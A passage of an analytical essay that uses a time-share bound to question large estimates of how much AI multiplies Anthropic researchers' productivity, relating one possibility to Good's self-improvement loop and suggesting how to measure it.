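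The large estimates of AI's contribution are hard to reconcile with that picture. If a researcher spends a tenth of the working week choosing what to try, and AI doesn't speed this up, the researcher can become at most ten times as productive, however fast everything else becomes. The staff's twelvefold figure would leave at most a twelfth of their former working time for anything that AI doesn't speed up, and the sixfold increase in the table at most a sixth. So either judgement takes up very little of a researcher's time, or Anthropic's models already help with it more than the company's description suggests, or the increase in labour is smaller than these estimates. The second possibility would bring the loop closest to the one Good described. The polls don't show which is true, but Anthropic could find out by recording how its researchers divide their time and comparing the quality of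 the experiments they choose with and without AI.
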